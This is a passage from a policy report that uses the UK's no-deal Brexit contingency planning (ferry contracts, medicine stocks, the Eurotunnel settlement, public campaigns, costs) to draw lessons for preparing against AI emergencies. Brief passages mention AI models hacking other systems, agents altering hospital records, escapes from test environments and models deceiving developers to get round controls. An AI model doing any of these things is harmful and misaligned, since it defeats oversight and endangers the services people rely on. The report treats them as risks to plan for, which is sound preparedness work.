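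Their contents needed more work because officials had written them for a no-deal exit. *The Product Safety and Metrology (Amendment) (EU Exit) Regulations 2020* (2020) amended two of the no-deal instruments to fit the new situation. In November 2020 a committee of MPs debated similar changes to rules on fish farming, seeds and plants (Parallel Parliament, 2020). Some of these changes were necessary because Northern Ireland now had its own arrangements with the EU.

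CCS and the health department had also drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. Katharine Hammond told the Covid-19 Inquiry that it became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. An unused draft for one emergency can therefore save time in another if somebody keeps it up to date.

### Exercises for AI emergencies

The US government's first AI incident exercise with companies, held in 2024, was small. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reported that CISA's joint programme with industry brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft office in Virginia for four hours. They worked through a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system and discussed how companies and agencies would share information. CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook and test it in a second exercise with critical infrastructure operators already using AI.

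The first exercise helped participants get to know each other, but it was very different from Yellow Rehearse. The participants were AI experts, so it didn't test whether a hospital's operations centre would understand them. CIGI's exercise with Canadian officials and RAND's crisis exercises are closer to Yellow Prime. These exercises give decision-makers a feel for the choices, but local services and companies also need to practise.

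A British equivalent of Rehearse could start with the sudden loss of a widely used model. Departments would open their operations centres, the AI Security Institute (AISI) would contact the developer, and local forums would report which services had stopped. The organisers should also take the model away from some participants, who may have come to rely on it for writing situation reports.

### Specialists and a trained reserve

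An AI emergency would need crisis managers and people who understand the technology. AISI has about a hundred technical specialists. Keeping a single post filled day and night takes about five people, so a hundred could cover about 20 posts if they stopped all their other work. Some would have to examine the model, while others advised ministers, dealt with the developer or explained the problem to departments. AISI could easily end up spreading its experts as thinly as Yellowhammer spread its liaison officers.

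To address part of this problem, a 2019 Cabinet Secretariat review recommended training a group of civil servants in crisis command and considering a formal reserve for emergencies. The government had no common standard for these skills, so departments had to recruit and train people afresh. It also could not search its staff records for the skills it needed, and the review suggested buying software to do so. CCS proposed a series of crisis management qualifications and began setting standards for the profession through a new programme in 2019 and 2020.

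A reserve for all kinds of emergency would not depend much on civil servants thinking an AI catastrophe likely, and floods and strikes would give them regular practice. The reserve would also need AI specialists from universities and companies, with their security clearances and contracts settled in advance. Engineers should not advise on whether to shut down their own employer's model, so the government would need people from several companies.

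Getting departments to release reservists could be the hardest part. In 2019 five departments could lend staff because Brexit affected them less than others. The loss of a popular AI model might leave every department short-handed at once, and each would have a good reason to keep its people. Departments should therefore agree in advance to release a fixed number of reservists, and the government could also recruit some retired officials, whom no department would have to release.

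### Why AI plans go out of date faster

Border plans went out of date fairly slowly because they described ports, roads and paperwork. The last revision of the traffic assumption came after four months and raised both ends of the range by five percentage points.

A plan for a particular AI model describes what the model can do, who uses it and how its developer can stop it. A new release can change all three, and planners may be slow to find out, especially if AISI loses access to American models again.

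The 2024 CISA exercise shows how quickly a scenario can become outdated. It covered incidents that threaten an AI system, other systems that the AI runs or has created, or the information on them. Officials who had practised only that scenario would have learned to defend an AI system, but not to stop one from attacking others, as they would have needed to do when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face two years later.

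General plans also go out of date, but more slowly. A review found that fuel protests, floods and foot-and-mouth disease in the early 2000s had shaped Britain's central crisis arrangements, according to Civil Service World's *'Significant overhaul is needed'*. A plan for an AI model could be out of date within months.

The exit legislation suggests one way to slow this down. Ministers had tied so many instruments to "exit day" that Parliament could postpone them all at once. An AI plan could similarly refer to an ability, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, and name the models that have it in a separate list, which AISI would update after each major release. The parts about who takes decisions and how hospitals get a backup service would then need checking only once a year.

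Methods for containing a model would still need frequent revision, because they depend on how it works and where it runs. AISI and the developers could test them in a half-day exercise before each major release, and run the full-scale exercise only once a year. They could plan roughly around the forecasts that developers make under the EU's code of practice, and hold an extra exercise whenever a model reaches a more dangerous tier earlier than forecast.

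## Buying medicines, ferries and other cover in advance

Training and exercises take little more than people's time. But the government has to pay for ferry space, warehouses and traffic controls before anyone knows whether the emergency will happen, and much of that money buys only a few months of cover. The government bought all three for a no-deal exit in March 2019, then had to decide what to do with them when the exit was delayed.

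### Medicines

The health department does not normally buy medicines. Hospitals, pharmacies and care homes get them from private suppliers, and the department steps in when something runs short. Officials had to find out how the goods reached the country before they could plan for no deal. The National Audit Office's *Exiting the EU* (2019) reports that 7,000 of the 12,300 medicines in use came from or via the EU, the vast majority over the short Channel crossings. So did more than half of the clinical consumables, such as syringes and gloves. Even a medicine made in Asia could have depended on a lorry getting through Calais.

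The department asked suppliers to build up six weeks' extra stock at their own expense, but could not order them to. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019), officials said that the supply chain normally held two to four weeks' stock, and that the extra six weeks' stock would also let the department know a drug was running low well before patients did.

Six weeks' extra stock would not have lasted through the worst case. The summer 2019 assumption was that traffic would be at 40–60% of normal on the first day and still at only 50–70% after three months. If a medicine kept arriving at 40% of its normal rate, the extra stock would run out in about ten weeks, and at 60% it would last 15 weeks. The department therefore needed other routes as well as stocks.

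By 20 September 2019, suppliers had reported six weeks' stock for 72% of medicine product lines and freight space on routes avoiding the short crossings for 25%. Some lines probably had both, so suppliers had reported neither for between 3% and 28% of lines.

The department also paid for several kinds of cover itself:

- In December 2018 and January 2019 it signed 12-month contracts with three storage companies for 58,850 pallets of space, 5,000 of them refrigerated. It paid to prepare the warehouses and let the space to suppliers at commercial rates. When its estimate of the need fell to 48,000 pallets, it ended one of the contracts. It expected the total cost to be £10.9 million.
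- It built a central stockpile of the most heavily used consumables, worth about £85 million by September.
- It hired a courier service for urgent goods, able to carry 50 pallets a day. The contracts were worth £25 million, of which the department expected to pay £3.9 million and the companies using the service the rest. The service was due to open on 1 November, the day after the planned exit.
- It asked the Department for Transport for 2,326 lorry spaces a week on ferries, 91% of all the space that the government wanted for essential goods.

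The warehouses and courier service were relatively cheap because the government paid mainly to have them available, and suppliers paid to use them.

Officials planned to decide medicine by medicine which needed ferry space. Chris Wormald, the department's most senior official, told MPs that they would rank medicines by the other arrangements in place, not by need. A life-saving drug with six weeks' stock in a warehouse could wait, while a less important one with no stock might have to travel on the first day. The Department for Transport would also hold back 10% of the ferry space each week for surprises.

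A month before the deadline, the auditors found that the government did not have a full picture of which suppliers were ready, had not yet secured the ferry space, and knew very little about social care. England had 24,000 regulated care providers, and 80% of care home companies ran a single home. The department had told providers to make plans with their suppliers rather than stockpile gloves and similar items, but it did not know how many had done so.

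### The ferry contracts of December 2018

In summer 2018, the Department for Transport's Brexit projects did not include extra ferry space. Officials began work on it in September. By the end of October, they expected the most severe disruption to last up to six months in the worst case, instead of about six weeks.

According to the National Audit Office's *The award of contracts for additional freight capacity on ferry services* (2019), the department considered nine options and chose to act immediately on new sea freight because operators needed three to four months to start a service. It would buy 20% of the tickets on each new service, enough to persuade an operator to run it, and the operator could sell the rest. The department hoped this would add capacity equal to 25% of normal traffic on the short crossings.

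The department estimated a benefit of about £1.3 billion if no deal happened, for £270 million of public money. On those figures, the purchase was worth making if the chance of no deal was more than about one in five. But the benefit was very uncertain. The department had based its estimate of the damage from no deal on a 2015 French ferry strike, which cut capacity by only about 8%.

Ferry operators offered much less than the department wanted. The department approached nine operators in confidence and gave them until 3 December to bid, but received no valid bids. A second attempt brought three. By then, operators thought a no-deal Brexit was more likely and were less willing to add British services. Those that did bid wanted the department to buy a larger share of the tickets.

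| Operator | Value of contracts | Share of the new space that the department bought | New space, as a share of normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittany Ferries | £46.6 million | 83% | 3.3% |
| DFDS | £42.1 million | 100% | 3.7% |
| Seaborne Freight | £13.8 million | 50% | 3.8% |

The total came to about £103 million for 11% of normal traffic, less than half of what the department had hoped for.

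Seaborne was a new company with no ships and no binding agreements with its ports. One of them, Ramsgate, had not had a ferry service since 2013. The department's engineering consultants warned of "significant execution risks", so its lawyers added milestones to the contract and a right to end it without paying if Seaborne missed them. Civil Service World's *DfT was warned of 'significant risks' before signing Seaborne Freight ferry contract* reported that the company's main financial backer pulled out in February 2019. The department then cancelled the contract at no cost.

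The clause protected the department's money but not the supply of medicines. Seaborne was due to provide over a third of the new ferry space, and the department lost that space seven weeks before exit day.

### Eurotunnel and the cancelled crossings

Public bodies must normally advertise a contract of this size. The department used an exemption for extreme urgency caused by events it could not have foreseen, and dealt privately with the operators it had picked. The process took 23 days. The National Audit Office's *Out-of-court settlement with Eurotunnel* (2019) estimated that the quickest public competition would have taken 45 days.

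Officials expected a legal challenge to the ferry contracts, thought they would probably lose it, and put the likely damages at no more than £20 million. They also expected any trial to come after 29 March, when a judge was unlikely to cancel ferries that were carrying medicines.

Eurotunnel, which runs the trains that carry lorries under the Channel, sued in January 2019 for about £80 million. It argued that subsidised ferries would take its customers and push down its prices for up to four years, even if the UK left with a deal. On 11 February the court set the trial for 1 March, early enough for a judge to cancel the ferry contracts before exit day. The department estimated that replacing them would cost an extra £40–97 million and that new services could not start before June. It settled for £33 million the day before the trial.

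The government could probably have avoided the case. The department needed to sign operators by the end of November to give them four months, and a 45-day public competition started by mid-October could have met that date. Officials argued that no deal only became a realistic possibility in October, but Yellowhammer had been running since June. Logistics Manager's *DfT Brexit plans rushed and risky say MPs* reported that the Public Accounts Committee also criticised the department for starting so late, even though it knew that ferry companies would need time. The department had one good reason for secrecy, since a public announcement might have prompted other freight companies to buy up the spare ships.

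Brittany Ferries and DFDS began their extra services on time on 29 March, when the UK was still in the EU. The contracts had no provision for a later start. The department tried to sell the space, then cancelled the contracts on 1 May. Baroness Vere, a transport minister, told the House of Lords that day that the cancellation had cost £43.8 million. A written answer in November, in Parallel Parliament's *Ferries* (2019), gave the payments as £51.4 million, with no explanation of the difference.

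### The ferry contracts of October 2019

For the October deadline, the department advertised for suppliers. It first set up a framework, a list of approved suppliers who have agreed to general terms and can later compete for specific contracts in a short competition. The process began 19 days late, on 30 July. The department's top official, Bernadette Kelly, told MPs that ministers had been reluctant to take firm decisions on no deal during the Conservative leadership election.

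To make up the time, the department split the 2,546 weekly lorry spaces it wanted into two equal competitions and, in one of them, favoured operators with existing services. It had also talked to the industry for much longer, and operators now knew what it wanted. Officials said the routes they were considering had about ten times the space needed.

The department signed six-month contracts with Brittany Ferries, DFDS, P&O and Stena Line on 11 October, according to the government's announcement, *Government signs contracts securing continued flow of vital medicines after Brexit* (2019). The contracts were worth up to £86.6 million, nearly as much as those it had cancelled in May. When the exit date moved again, the department arranged with the operators to have the space available from 31 January instead, at a cost of about £8 million.

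That figure leaves out anything the department paid after the UK left with an agreement. But the National Audit Office also concluded in September 2020 that the second purchase had cost taxpayers considerably less and had been a better way to find space.

The framework remained in place after the contracts ended. The Department for Transport's official notice set its term at four years and its estimated value at £300 million, and defined it to cover "Disruption Events" in general. In October 2020 the department bought more than 3,000 lorry spaces a week from the same four companies for the end of the transition period, according to its announcement, *Government secures critical freight flows as UK nears end of transition period* (2020). City A.M.'s *Four ferry firms sign £80m post-Brexit freight deal* put the total at £77.6 million. The entry on Contracts Finder (2020), the government's procurement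 site, for the Brittany Ferries service between Portsmouth and Le Havre records a purchase through a framework. Bidding closed on 7 September, and the department awarded the contract about five weeks later, on 13 October.

### Roads in Kent

Operation Brock was the contingency plan for lorries that could not cross. The National Audit Office reported in March 2020 that the Department for Transport expected to have spent £69 million on it by the end of that month, more than it had paid to cancel the ferry contracts.

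Brock was in some ways simpler to arrange. The government already controlled the motorway, so it did not need to find a willing operator or risk a lawsuit from a competitor. It could remove the lane layout in April and bring in new restrictions in October. Brock would not have helped get medicines across the Channel, but it would have managed a queue in the same way whether customs checks, a strike or a storm had caused it.

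In August 2019 the department also announced £30 million for ports and the roads and railways that serve them, about half of it for no-deal planning. Kelly told MPs that the money would be useful whatever happened on 31 October. But with two months to go, the department could choose only projects that were nearly ready to start.

### What expired and what lasted

| Purchase | What expired | What lasted |
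|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' medicine stocks | The stock itself, as companies sold it or it reached its expiry date | The map of supply routes and a list of contacts at every supplier |
| Warehouses | The space, after 12 months | Experience of how much space suppliers would need |
| Ferry contracts of December 2018 | The space, in May 2019 | Knowledge of the operators and of the legal risks |
| Ferry contracts of October 2019 | The space, after six months | The four-year framework |
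| Operation Brock | The lane layout, between deadlines | The plan and the holding sites |

Cover for a particular date is like insurance, because the buyer pays for a period of protection and gets nothing back if nothing goes wrong. Buying it again for each new deadline is expensive, so the power to move the date is worth paying for. Knowledge and frameworks cost less to keep and can help in emergencies that nobody had in mind, as the medicines work later did in the pandemic.

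But a framework does not reserve anything, so if every country had wanted ferries in the same week, the department would have had a list of approved companies but no ships. Planners need to reserve anything that will be scarce in the emergency, and can rely on a framework for the rest.

### Cover for AI services

Nobody can stockpile six weeks' supply of a commercial AI model, because customers use it over the internet and lose it when the developer switches it off. But most of the medicines programme has an AI counterpart, starting with the mapping of supplies. Each department would list the services that use AI and the model behind each one, including models inside other companies' products. A hospital might buy dictation software from a British company and not know that it runs on an American model.

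The nearest thing to a buffer stock is the ability to do the work by hand, which planners can measure in days. Suppose an office works at 60% of its normal rate for 30 days without its model. It builds up a backlog of 12 days' work, which would take another 120 working days to clear if staff then worked 10% faster than normal. A benefits office could not make claimants wait that long, so it would need extra staff from the first week. An office that archives documents could let the work pile up.

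Manual cover goes out of date as staff who know the old method leave and the rest forget it. Managers could renew it by having a few staff handle some real cases without AI every month, and by keeping written instructions that a newcomer could follow.

A second model from another company, like a ferry from another port, helps only if the same event would not stop both. Several leading models failed on the same morning in September 2026, and a government order could restrict several American developers at once. Two products that use the same model or run in the same data centre count as one supplier. Offices should also send the second model a small share of their everyday work, because instructions written for one model often produce worse results on another.

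Rival developers might not have enough computing power to serve everyone who lost access to a popular model, so governments should reserve some in advance, with the right to change the dates. They could pay a retainer and charge each office for what it uses, as the health department did with its courier service. They should open the arrangement to every qualified developer, since a guaranteed government contract for one company would give its rivals the kind of grievance that Eurotunnel had.

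Wormald's rule would be a good way to share out this reserve. Services with no other cover should come first, even if they seem less important than those that can manage by hand for a fortnight. A small part of the reserve should stay unallocated, because some offices will not discover that they depend on the model until the day of the disruption.

Offline copies of AI models are the closest equivalent to a stockpile. A department can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its weights, and run it on its own computers. This model may be weaker than the one it replaces, but it could still summarise letters or sort requests, and nobody abroad could switch it off. The department would need to buy the hardware and replace the model as better ones appear.

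It should also keep copies of its essential records and software where no AI system can reach them. If an AI agent with access to a hospital's systems misbehaves, staff will not know which files it changed, and backups that it could also have altered would be of little use.

Small organisations could not do most of this. A care home with one manager will not reserve computing power or run its own model. Given the no-deal experience, the government should not assume that the home has followed written advice either. The local council could offer a shared backup service and a telephone number, and check which homes have signed up.

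A framework agreement would suit the outside specialists that a trained reserve needs, because the government could agree their rates and response times in advance. Five weeks was fast for arranging ferries but would be too slow in an AI emergency, so the agreement would have to let officials call in specialists within hours, without another round of bidding.

The Eurotunnel case is a reason to do this soon. The department's lawyers doubted that a court would accept that no deal was an unforeseen event by late 2018. Ministers who spent 2026 warning the public about AI incidents would have an even weaker case for hiring a company without competition during one.

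The cheapest cover is an agreed contact at each major AI company who can be reached at any hour and has the authority to restrict a model or explain why it has stopped. The government would need a single desk of its own, like the command centre that the health department set up for medicine suppliers in 2019. Both sides would also need a way to prove who they are, because a criminal posing as an official might persuade a developer to cut off a hospital. Staff on the desk should call each contact every few months, at night as well as during the day, to check that somebody answers.

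## Preparing businesses and others outside government

A hospital would struggle to manage without its AI model if nobody had told it how, even if officials and AI companies could reach each other at any hour. The government had the same problem with the border when it planned for a no-deal exit. By April 2019 departments had most of the systems, sites and staff they thought they needed, according to the National Audit Office. Lorries would still have queued, because so many traders were not ready.

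### Work that only outsiders could do

After a no-deal Brexit, a British firm that had only sold to the EU would have needed an identification number, someone able to complete customs declarations, and a haulier whose drivers carried the right papers. The tax authority estimated that 150,000 to 250,000 traders would have to make a declaration for the first time, and that the number of declarations could rise from 55 million to 270 million a year. The country had about 4,000 customs agents to help these traders.

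The government could make it easier for businesses to prepare but could not do it for them. For example, it offered a simplified procedure that let importers give less information before their goods arrived, but by 8 October 2019 only about 25,000 traders had registered for it. Officials could not write to many of the smallest firms, because the tax authority did not know which firms outside the VAT system traded with the EU. In the October worst case, planners assumed that 30–60% of all traders would be ready, but only 5–20% of small and medium-sized firms.

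DExEU was slow to notice the gap. The National Audit Office found that DExEU tracked what departments had to do but did not consider who else had to act or whether they were ready. A department could therefore finish a registration system on time and report success even if hardly anyone had registered.

### Confidential talks and technical notices

Officials began mapping the effects of exit in summer 2016, but for two years they shared their no-deal plans mainly with selected companies and trade bodies. They often asked these organisations to sign non-disclosure agreements. Philip Rycroft, then DExEU's top official, confirmed the practice to a House of Commons committee and said much of the work was sensitive because of the negotiations.

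The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Industry and pharmacy bodies confirm signing government ‘gagging orders’* named four organisations that had signed them, including those representing community pharmacies and medicine wholesalers. Martin Sawer, who ran the wholesalers' association, said that the industry signed in early 2018 and that people were more comfortable discussing hypothetical situations in confidence. But Warwick Smith, who represented makers of generic medicines, complained, "We know a lot more than we're allowed to tell our members."

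Both men had a point. Confidential talks are a sensible way to test an unfinished plan, but thousands of firms would learn what to do mainly from the people in those talks. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee found that the environment department's non-disclosure agreements had left smaller firms "unaware and ill-prepared" compared with the big industry bodies, according to PoliticsHome's *Ministers' 'excessive secrecy' has blocked food and chemical firms' Brexit preparations*. The committee also criticised the Department for Transport, which could not tell MPs what its agreements covered, as The New European's *Government accused of using NDAs to hide Brexit no deal* reported.

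The government's first general instructions were 106 technical notices, published between August and October 2018, which explained what people might need to do if there was no deal. The auditors put the gap before a possible exit at nine months at most, but the first notices came out on 23 August, according to the International Trade Compliance Update, a little over seven months before 29 March 2019. Richard Burnett, chief executive of the Road Haulage Association, called the government's information "too little, too late" in the association's *RHA responds to implementation of Brexit report*.

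The auditors found that officials had delayed communication in the hope of more certainty. This was a poor reason to wait, since the notices were conditional on no deal. The EU's customs rules for outside countries already existed, so officials could have explained in 2017 what exporters would have to do if those rules applied to Britain. Some policies were harder to explain early, particularly for the Irish border, where firms still lacked details in October 2019.

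On 22 August 2019, ten weeks before the next deadline, the government stopped using non-disclosure agreements in most cases. Johnstone (2019), in *Government ditches non-disclosure agreements for Brexit preparations*, reported that trade groups had complained they could not properly tell their members how to prepare. Business representatives told the auditors that by then some firms were overwhelmed by the amount of information, and some in Northern Ireland were unwilling or unable to pay to prepare a third time.

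### The "Get ready for Brexit" campaign

The government launched the campaign on 1 September 2019 with a budget of £100 million, and had spent £46 million when the campaign stopped on 28 October. The National Audit Office's *EU Exit* (2020) describes two parts, an "air" campaign of advertising for everyone and a "ground" campaign of events and direct advice for people who needed to do something specific, such as hauliers.

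Officials planned the advertising in about six weeks, though the Cabinet Office's own guidance allows five months for a television campaign. They compared three budgets. With £15 million, 99.2% of the population could see the adverts an average of 17 times. With up to £60 million, 99.9% could see them an average of 45 times, and with up to £100 million, the same share could see them more than 65 times. Nobody estimated whether seeing the adverts more often would make people more likely to act.

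Only the largest budget included extensive ground activity, which, according to the business case, was the part that would get people to act. Yet officials allocated £57 million to advertising and £26 million to the ground campaign. They had also identified 26 priority actions for the public and businesses, such as renewing a passport or registering to trade, but only two had both a measurable goal and a plan for checking progress.

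| What officials measured | Result |
|---|---|
| People who recalled the campaign | 58%, or 73% when shown an advert |
| People who had looked for information or begun to | 32–37% each week; 34% when the campaign stopped |
| Passport renewals | About a quarter above the normal forecast |
| International driving permits | 15,658 in the week to 20 October, up from 8,451 five weeks earlier |
| Online tool for checking what to do | 2.6 million started it; 1.7 million finished |

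The share of people looking for information barely moved, and the Public Accounts Committee later criticised the Cabinet Office for being unable to show that the campaign had left people better prepared, according to PoliticsHome's *Public will be left confused by simultaneous Covid-19 and Brexit messaging* (2020). That share is hard to interpret because officials never estimated how many people needed to act, and someone with no plans to travel or trade could reasonably have ignored the adverts. The passport and permit figures are better evidence that some people acted, but officials did not work out how many of either the country needed.

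Doubt about the exit date probably also mattered. In weekly surveys, between 36% and 53% of people thought the UK was likely to leave on 31 October. The Cabinet Office itself cut spending on 17 October, when ministers announced a new deal, and raised it again four days later.

The ground campaign reached few people, but sometimes very cheaply. The Department for Work and Pensions texted British pensioners living in the EU and expected about 16,000 calls to its helpline. It got 21, all from people asking whether the message was genuine. The business department's roadshows drew 2,184 people, close to their target of 2,200. That was few compared with the 150,000 or more traders who would have to make their first declaration. The campaign also set aside £1.5 million for local councils, which could have reached small firms and vulnerable residents, but had spent only about £1,000 of it by the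 end of October.

### Project Starling and Project Kingfisher

Project Starling was a £108 million set of government measures to help businesses prepare. DExEU coordinated it and departments ran the work. The Cabinet Secretariat listed a public information campaign, online guidance, about 90 advice and outreach schemes, and some financial help, such as grants for legal advice. The £108 million probably overlaps with the budget of "Get ready for Brexit", so adding the two could count some money twice.

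Project Kingfisher, the Treasury's rescue scheme, covered only companies with good long-term prospects that were strategically important or whose closure would do disproportionate harm. The Treasury gave it a team of 20 and tested the process at least twice between August and November 2019.

Ministers and officials disagreed about what both projects covered. Some ministers mistook Kingfisher for a standing emergency programme, while others expected its data on vulnerable industries to guide long-term investment. Business department officials thought no deal could cause more failures than the government's processes could handle.

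Neither project would have rescued a sound company that had permanently lost its European customers. Starling would have given it advice, but Kingfisher excluded firms that needed to adjust to permanent change. The business department proposed a transition fund for such companies, but the Treasury was wary of treating individual investments as a strategy. An AI emergency would also raise the question of whether to support firms facing permanent change. A short-term loan could save a firm that had lost access to its AI model for a month, but it would not help a call centre whose clients had switched to AI permanently.

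### Ireland and the Netherlands

The Dutch government began urging firms to prepare at the end of 2016, according to its own overview of no-deal measures. Ireland followed in March 2017, when the Department of Enterprise published a minister's warning to companies that "time is of the essence". Both governments warned firms well before Britain published its technical notices.

Ireland's main tool was an online scorecard. A company answered questions about areas such as its finances, staff and suppliers, and received a list of suggested actions. According to ministerial answers in Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, the scorecard had 1,100 users by June 2017 (Oireachtas, 2017), 1,909 by that December and 7,211 by July 2020 (Oireachtas, 2020). The state agency behind it had also held advice clinics in 11 places, from Letterkenny to Waterford, by February 2019 (Oireachtas, 2019). These figures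 show that companies used the help, but not whether they acted on it. In 2020 the agency was still encouraging its clients to carry out their plans.

The Dutch evidence is better because the government surveyed firms more than once. *Lidmaatschap van de Europese Unie* (Keijzer and Kaag 2018), a letter to parliament from two Dutch ministers, reported on firms that dealt with the UK or were considering it. The share making substantial preparations rose from 10% in 2017 to 18% in 2018, and the share not preparing at all fell from 55% to 46%. Among firms with no direct British business, 22% expected some effect, but 90% were doing nothing to prepare. About 35,000 Dutch firms traded with the UK and had never traded outside the EU's single market.

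An early start therefore helped only modestly. Nearly two years after the Dutch government's first appeals, almost half of the most exposed firms had done nothing. The Irish Times' *Brexit is a big blue furry monster say the Dutch* (2019) reported that in early 2019 the Netherlands was among the best-prepared EU countries, but its government still worried that too few businesses understood the risks. The government had just launched a large advertising campaign as part of a €100 million programme.

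A firm date did not solve the problem either. In 2020 British firms knew that the transition would end on 31 December, but Motor Transport reported that the auditors thought 40–70% of loaded lorries bound for the EU would not have the right customs papers. That left 30–60% ready, the same range that planners had assumed in October 2019. The comparison is not entirely fair, because firms in 2020 were also dealing with Covid-19 and did not yet know the terms of trade. But planners should expect many organisations to be unprepared, however early the warnings start.

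### What AI developers have to report

In 2018 firms needed information that the government had, but in an AI emergency officials would depend on AI companies for most of the information. A developer would often be the first to learn that its model had misbehaved, and only the developer could search its own logs or withdraw a model running on its servers.

Lawmakers have begun to require this. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the New York and California laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) covers the Illinois law. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act imposes the duty.

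| Law | In force from | Main duties for developers of the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Report serious incidents "without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice sets a limit of two days for the worst cases |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; publish safety frameworks; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; publish safety frameworks |
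| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two state laws, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue, so fear of bad publicity may be a stronger reason to comply.

A government would learn from a report which model was involved and what the developer believed had happened. By comparing reports from several companies, it could also find a pattern that no single company could see, such as the same kind of escape from different test environments.

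Many disruptions would never produce an incident report. SB 53, as California's legislature passed it in 2025, counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but not during a test designed to provoke that behaviour, so some of the 2026 incidents might not have qualified. Withdrawing a popular model is not a safety incident, even if thousands of offices stop work.

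The deadlines also start too late and run too long for an emergency response. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even New York's 72 hours would be most of the working week for a hospital that lost its records system on a Monday.

The Future Society argues that "reporting is not response". A report does not give officials the power to stop a model, nor does it necessarily identify which hospitals use it or what they should do next. California's reports go to the state's emergency services office, which has no duty to warn a council in Kent. The quick-reporting principle in Britain's proposed Manchester Compact does not set a deadline or specify whom to call.

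Governments could make the reports more useful by deciding in advance what happens when one arrives. An official would telephone the developer the same day, ask which services depend on the model, and warn the departments responsible for them. The government should also set a time limit, perhaps a day, for telling users through a short public notice that leaves out technical details useful to attackers. Without a time limit, officials could easily repeat the mistake of 2018, when businesses did not know what was coming even though their trade bodies did.

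### Telling the users of AI

Governments can publish advice to users now and make it conditional, as the technical notices were. A page for GP surgeries might explain how to take notes and send referrals if their AI service stops, and whom to tell if it starts changing records.

Trade bodies and councils should deliver this advice through funded events and visits, because small organisations are the least likely to find it themselves. Before the work starts, officials should choose a measure of what organisations have done, such as the share of surgeries that have worked for a morning without AI, and set a target for it. They should survey the same kinds of organisation regularly, as the Dutch government set out to do, and move money to the groups that are falling behind.

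The 21 pensioners who rang to check a text message were sensible to do so. During an AI emergency, criminals could send convincing fake instructions to thousands of offices at once, so the government should tell people beforehand which number and website it will use for real warnings.

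## What the preparation cost and how much was wasted

The National Audit Office found that departments had spent at least £4.4 billion preparing to leave the EU by 31 January 2020, the day the UK left. The Treasury had made £6.3 billion available. Advertising cost £77 million, less than 2% of the spending, and most of the rest went on staff, computer systems and buildings.

The Treasury had provided most of the £4.4 billion for work that the UK would need however it left the EU, so the total overstates the cost of preparing for no deal. Departments could rarely separate this work from no-deal preparation. For example, the trade department had to replace the EU's database of tariffs with or without a deal, though an agreement might change the tariffs in it.

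### Where the money went

| What it paid for | Amount | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | £1.9 billion | More than 22,000 people at the peak in October 2019 |
| Systems and other activities | £1.5 billion | £828 million for buildings and computer systems; grants, including to local councils |
| Outside advice | £288 million | Consultants and lawyers |
| Uncategorised | £0.6 billion | Spending that departments could not assign to a category |

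The parts do not quite add up to £4.4 billion because of rounding.

Departments spent £35 million in the first financial year after the referendum, £399 million in the second, and about 90% of the total in the last 22 months. The environment department, the Home Office and the tax authority together spent more than half of the total. The Home Office spent much of its money on a system to register an estimated 3.5 million EU citizens living in Britain, which it needed with or without a deal.

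### Why £4.4 billion is a minimum

Nobody in government had a total, so the auditors had to ask each department for its figures. The Treasury tracks spending by type, such as staff or computers, not by cross-government aims such as preparing for Brexit. It first asked departments to report their exit spending in 2018–19, but their answers came in forms it could not add together. DExEU's monthly progress reports did not cover costs.

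Many departments had to estimate parts of their Brexit spending, and nobody had audited the figures. Most departments could not tell how much time staff with other duties had spent on Brexit, so they generally counted only staff who worked on it full-time. They also left out the cost of staff borrowed for less than six months. Some omitted part of their spending in the first two years, and nobody centrally collected figures on what local councils had spent.

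Departments also took £301 million from their existing budgets. The Foreign Office asked its front-line directorates to find savings of 10% and used part of the money for exit work. The total includes the £301 million but not the effect of the savings on other work.

The auditors did not judge whether the spending was value for money. The National Audit Office concluded later that year that the departments couldn't judge this either, because they lacked the information they needed, including what projects had cost.

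### The money for no deal alone

The Treasury provided money specifically for no deal only from August 2019, less than three months before the deadline. It made about £2 billion available, in two parts:

| Fund | Made available | Allocated |
|---|---|---|
| Additional no-deal funding | £1,024 million | £934 million |
| No-deal reserve | £1,000 million | £342 million |
| Total | £2,024 million | £1,276 million |

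The £1.28 billion is only a rough guide to the cost of preparing for no deal. Departments may not have spent it all. At the end of January they still had £1 billion of their allocations for the year unspent because, according to the National Audit Office, they had scaled down spending as no deal became less likely. But the figure also leaves out work done before the fund existed, including the first ferry contracts and the first Yellowhammer operation.

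The reserve was sensible because it let the Treasury promise ministers £1 billion for an emergency and then release only about a third of it. Buying £1 billion of cover in August would have reassured people just as much, but the government would have got little of the money back.

### The losses that departments reported

Treasury rules define two types of loss that matter here:

- A fruitless payment is one that a department has to make because the recipient is entitled to it, although the department gets nothing useful in return. Departments must always report these to Parliament.
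- A constructive loss occurs when a department properly orders and pays for something, then finds that it does not need it or that it is less useful than expected, perhaps because policy has changed. Departments have to report these only if they are significant.

By March 2020 departments had reported £92 million of losses from exit work. The transport department reported £50 million in fruitless payments to ferry companies for the cancelled crossings and £33 million paid to settle with Eurotunnel. The health department reported a constructive loss of £8.9 million on a dedicated channel for urgent medical supplies, arranged in case of border delays.

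The £92 million is about 2% of the £4.4 billion. But all of it came from the accounts for 2018–19, when departments spent £1.65 billion, so it is nearly 6% of that year's spending. The accounts for 2019–20, which would cover the October deadline, were not ready.

The rules also group together different kinds of loss. The Eurotunnel settlement ended a lawsuit that the department could probably have avoided by holding a public competition. The ferry payments were for cover that the country turned out not to need, which is no more wasteful than insuring a house that does not burn down. The government wastes money when it pays extra because of a bad contract. Moving the October ferry contracts to a new date cost about £8 million. The first contracts had no such option, which probably accounts for much of the £50 million.

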